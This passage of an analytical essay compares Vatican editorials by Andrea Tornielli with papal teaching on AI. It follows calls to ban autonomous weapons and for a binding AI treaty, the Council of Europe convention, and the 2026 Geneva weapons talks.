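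Tornielli's editorial does not mention the ban. It appeared 35 minutes after the G7 session began at 14:55, so Tornielli had probably written it beforehand. Still, a reader who relied on it that afternoon would have learned that the pope wanted oversight of weapons but missed his stronger demand for a ban. Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024) included the ban in its summary of the speech.

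*Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note published in January 2025, repeated the call for a ban and gave further reasons. It argues that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which undermines the principle that war must be a last resort, and that they could set off a destabilising arms race. It also defines a moral agent more fully than the message had, as someone who decides freely, accepts the consequences and can follow their conscience.

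Tornielli's 7 February 2025 editorial on AI comments on this note. This time he included the point about lethal choices, calling it "unacceptable" to entrust a machine with the choice to take human lives, and he wrote that moral responsibility remains with the people who design and use AI. He also wrote that AI "does not think", which is blunter than the note itself. A footnote in the note allows people to speak of machines thinking if they make clear that they mean calculation.

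Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who plainly think and make decisions but are not fully responsible for what they do. Sending children into battle is wrong partly for that reason. Tornielli's case against autonomous weapons would therefore hold even if everyone agreed that AI thinks, provided that it still could not be responsible for its acts.

Leo XIV made the position a rule in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), on which Tornielli also wrote an editorial. Paragraph 198 states that "it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". Leo argues that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person", which is close to Sparrow's point about respect. The rule is broader than Francis's call for a ban because it covers any irreversible decision, and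 it carries more authority because it appears in an encyclical. Leo also shares the worry about distance, writing that technology which lets people attack without seeing a human face lowers the moral threshold of conflict.

The rule clearly excludes a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself. It is less clear whether it excludes a system like Maven, which leaves the decision to a person who may have little time to make it. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), the American bishops' guide, summarises paragraph 200 as requiring a clear chain of responsibility and "self-aware, responsible human control" over lethal force. By that standard, an officer who approves 160 targets without reviewing them has entrusted the decisions to the machine, even though each approval is in her name.

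## The proposed AI treaty and the themes the editorial omits

Francis wants governments to regulate more than weapons. In the eighth and last part of the message, he urges the "global community of nations" to adopt a binding international treaty on the "development and use of artificial intelligence in its many forms". Unlike a declaration or a set of guidelines, such a treaty would create legal duties for the states that join it.

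The wording is broad. "Development" could cover a company training a model, and "use" could cover the bank or immigration office that buys it. "In its many forms" includes drones as well as the mortgage, hiring and asylum systems that Francis worries about earlier in the message. Banning all autonomous weapons would therefore be only a small part of what he asked governments to do.

Under Francis's proposal, states would regulate AI within their own borders, while international organisations would help them reach agreements and coordinate "their application and enforcement". He wants regulation to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and he wants the people debating it to listen to "the poor, the powerless and others who often go unheard". That last request is hard to meet because only governments vote on treaties, and a refugee whose asylum claim an algorithm has rejected may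 have no government willing to speak for her.

Francis does not say which acts the treaty should prohibit, how inspectors would check compliance, what would happen to a state that broke the rules, or which body should negotiate them. His closest answer on enforcement is a footnote citing *Fratelli tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, where he argues for international institutions with the power to impose sanctions. These gaps make it hard to tell when a government has done what he asked, though a pope doesn't need to draft treaties, and governments could have rejected a list of banned acts at once.

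### What readers of Vatican News would learn

Tornielli's 2024 editorial does not mention the proposed AI treaty, surveillance, work, disinformation or education. It is a short piece built around one story, so it need not cover all eight parts of the message. Most of these omissions matter little because the subjects would not help to explain Petrov's decision.

Unlike the other themes, the treaty concerns what governments should do about the danger Tornielli describes. In his account, one man's judgment averted catastrophe, so a reader could reasonably conclude that armies need better officers. Francis also wanted legal obligations that would apply no matter who was on duty.

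The same website had covered the message very differently on the day of its release. Zengarini's report, *In World Peace Day message, Pope warns of risks of AI for peace*, mentions the treaty in the summary under the headline and again in the closing section. It is dated 11:35 on 14 December 2023, five minutes after the press conference was due to start. It follows the message roughly in order, covering disinformation, election interference, surveillance, social credit and education, and briefly mentions the workplace.

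Zengarini's section on weapons reports the pope's concern about lethal autonomous weapons and about terrorists obtaining sophisticated arms, but leaves out his demand for human oversight. Tornielli's editorial includes that demand but omits the proposed treaty, which Zengarini reports. Neither piece mentions that Francis wanted the poor to have a say in the rules.

### The Council of Europe's convention

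The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the closest thing to the treaty Francis asked for. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, four weeks before Tornielli's editorial appeared. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, the 46 members negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, and any country can join. The Holy See was one of the 11. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind.

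Article 3 of the convention excludes matters of national defence. The convention could therefore govern a city's use of face recognition but not an army's use of drones, and it does not cover the weapons in the passage Tornielli quoted. The same article lets governments either apply the convention's obligations to private companies directly or deal with those companies through other measures. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU said it would apply the obligations through its own AI Act.

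The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Israel and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU is not a member of the Council, so four more signatories must ratify the convention, at least three of them members. It cannot take effect before 2027 because more than three months must pass after the fifth ratification. China, Russia and the Holy See have not signed it, although the Holy See took part in the negotiations.

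### The weapons talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026.

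A treaty on autonomous weapons had a good deal to build on. In August the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, judged that an expert group's draft already reflected "areas of convergence" among states, though the ICRC wanted more in any binding text. In October 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and halfway through it the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

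Russia delayed the conference on its first day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines, as Imogen Foulkes (2026) reported for NPR. Leo XIV had backed the Red Cross's call to draft binding rules within a year.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a text that committed them to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions and restrictions.

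The states eventually agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold, who writes for a legal group that campaigns for a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This slightly overstates the American success, because the compromise sets an earlier deadline than Washington proposed and leaves binding rules possible. But no state took on a new legal duty, and each can still veto whatever comes next.

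### Whether a general treaty could work

A sceptic would first object that the treaty would be hard to enforce. Missile silos are large and fixed, so one country can count another's from space. But a software setting may be the only difference between a drone that needs its operator's approval to fire and one that doesn't, and a soldier could change that setting after inspectors had left. A treaty between states also does little to restrain people outside governments. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

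Rivalry makes this worse, because a government that can't check whether its rival is complying has a reason to cheat first. The countries with the most advanced weapons also have the most to lose from new rules, and some of them resisted in Geneva. The United States largely prefers each state to impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, who wanted negotiations: "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Companies have replaced their leading models several times since the Council of Europe's ministers adopted their convention in 2024, and the convention still needs ratifications.

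The broad treaty Francis asks for would also be harder to agree on, because the more a treaty covers, the more governments will find something in it to refuse. The easiest way to win them over is to take out the hardest subjects. The Council of Europe's convention has no rules for armies, so the states that most need such rules could sign it without changing what their forces do. On this view, governments would do better with national laws and a few narrow agreements.

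The objection about speed is the easiest of these to answer. A rule that a person must make the decision to kill does not go out of date when drones get faster. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the Red Cross, told NPR that the ethical problem with leaving such decisions to an algorithm is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Other rules will need updating, but negotiators can put general principles in a main treaty and the details in separate protocols. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons already works this way, with five protocols on particular kinds of weapon.

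A treaty would also be easier to enforce for much of what Francis had in mind than for weapons. An asylum office has files, and the people it turns away can complain to a court, so a treaty could require governments to keep records and allow appeals. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. None of this would expose a secret setting in a drone, but a treaty can be worth having even if inspectors catch only some violations.

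Rivalry is harder to overcome, but it is one of the best reasons for a treaty, because a competitor that slows down alone falls behind. AI companies have described a similar problem. Wagman (2026) quotes Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said at the launch of Leo's encyclical that AI companies face incentives "that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI leaders, himself included, should not be the ones to decide the technology's future. Both were speaking about companies, but governments in an arms race are in much the same position.

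Willing states could also negotiate a treaty outside the consensus process, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and several of Russia's European neighbours have recently left it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might well also fail to attract the major military powers and later lose members.

The two things Francis asks for are therefore in some tension. A treaty that covers AI "in its many forms" is likely to be weak wherever powerful states disagree, and a strict treaty is likely to be narrow. The most realistic way to pursue both seems to be a general convention with modest duties and stricter protocols for states willing to accept them, which the message does not rule out.

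### Governance in Tornielli's 2026 editorial

By May 2026, Tornielli was writing mainly about who governs AI. His *Remaining human in the age of algorithms* introduces Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* and gives AI in warfare a single sentence, but much more space to concentrated economic and technological power. It also mentions disinformation, work and the education of users, which he had left out in 2024.

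Most of the argument about power is Leo's, and Tornielli usually makes this clear. He quotes the pope as writing that "major economic and technological actors", not governments, control the data, computers and online platforms on which AI depends. He also reports Leo's view that patents, algorithms and data are among the goods that should benefit everyone, so their owners have duties to society.

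Tornielli opens with "enormous concentrations of technological power beyond all control", a stronger claim than Pope Leo's statement, which he quotes, that concentrated power "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". Leo's wording is easier to defend because companies do face some laws, including the EU's AI Act. Tornielli also says that new technologies are already shifting costs onto poorer regions, but he gives no example.

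Tornielli also thinks the encyclical puts an end to the "misunderstanding" of people who trust in free markets and dismiss what popes have taught about the shared governance of AI, ecology, unjust economic structures and war. O'Brien (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, lists the same four subjects in the same order, but presents the point as something Leo "states bluntly". O'Brien cites Tornielli elsewhere in the article, so he may have attributed Tornielli's judgment to the pope.

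The encyclical's best-known phrase, the call to "disarm" AI, needs the same care. ITdaily's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* places it in paragraph 110. Tornielli explains the phrase as discrediting "the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He gives a military-sounding word a political meaning here, whereas in 2024 he focused on weapons in a message about AI in general.

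Leo's own explanation is wider than Tornielli's. Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be free of the logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared it to nuclear energy, which should serve everyone, and added that disarming was not enough because "we must build". The difference matters for autonomous weapons. If an elected government kept them under firm political control, the danger in Tornielli's explanation, a company claiming a right to govern, would not arise, but the weapons would still be instruments of death.

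Tornielli's view of the technology, or at least his emphasis, also shifted a little. In February 2025 he stressed that AI is a tool. In 2026 he reports Leo's warning that technology "is not a simple tool", because it begins to determine what matters once people judge everything by it. The two statements are compatible, since a machine that cannot think can still change what a ministry or a company values. But the second makes it much clearer why using AI carefully would not be enough and why someone has to govern how companies design it.

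Some of this change reflects the document he was introducing, and it doesn't prove that Tornielli had changed his mind. Francis's message already discussed governance when Tornielli chose to write about Petrov. Even in 2026 he does not mention a treaty. He reports Leo's call for legal frameworks, independent oversight and a political system "that does not abdicate its task". A single country could provide all of these, but Francis had argued that AI's global scale also calls for agreements between countries.
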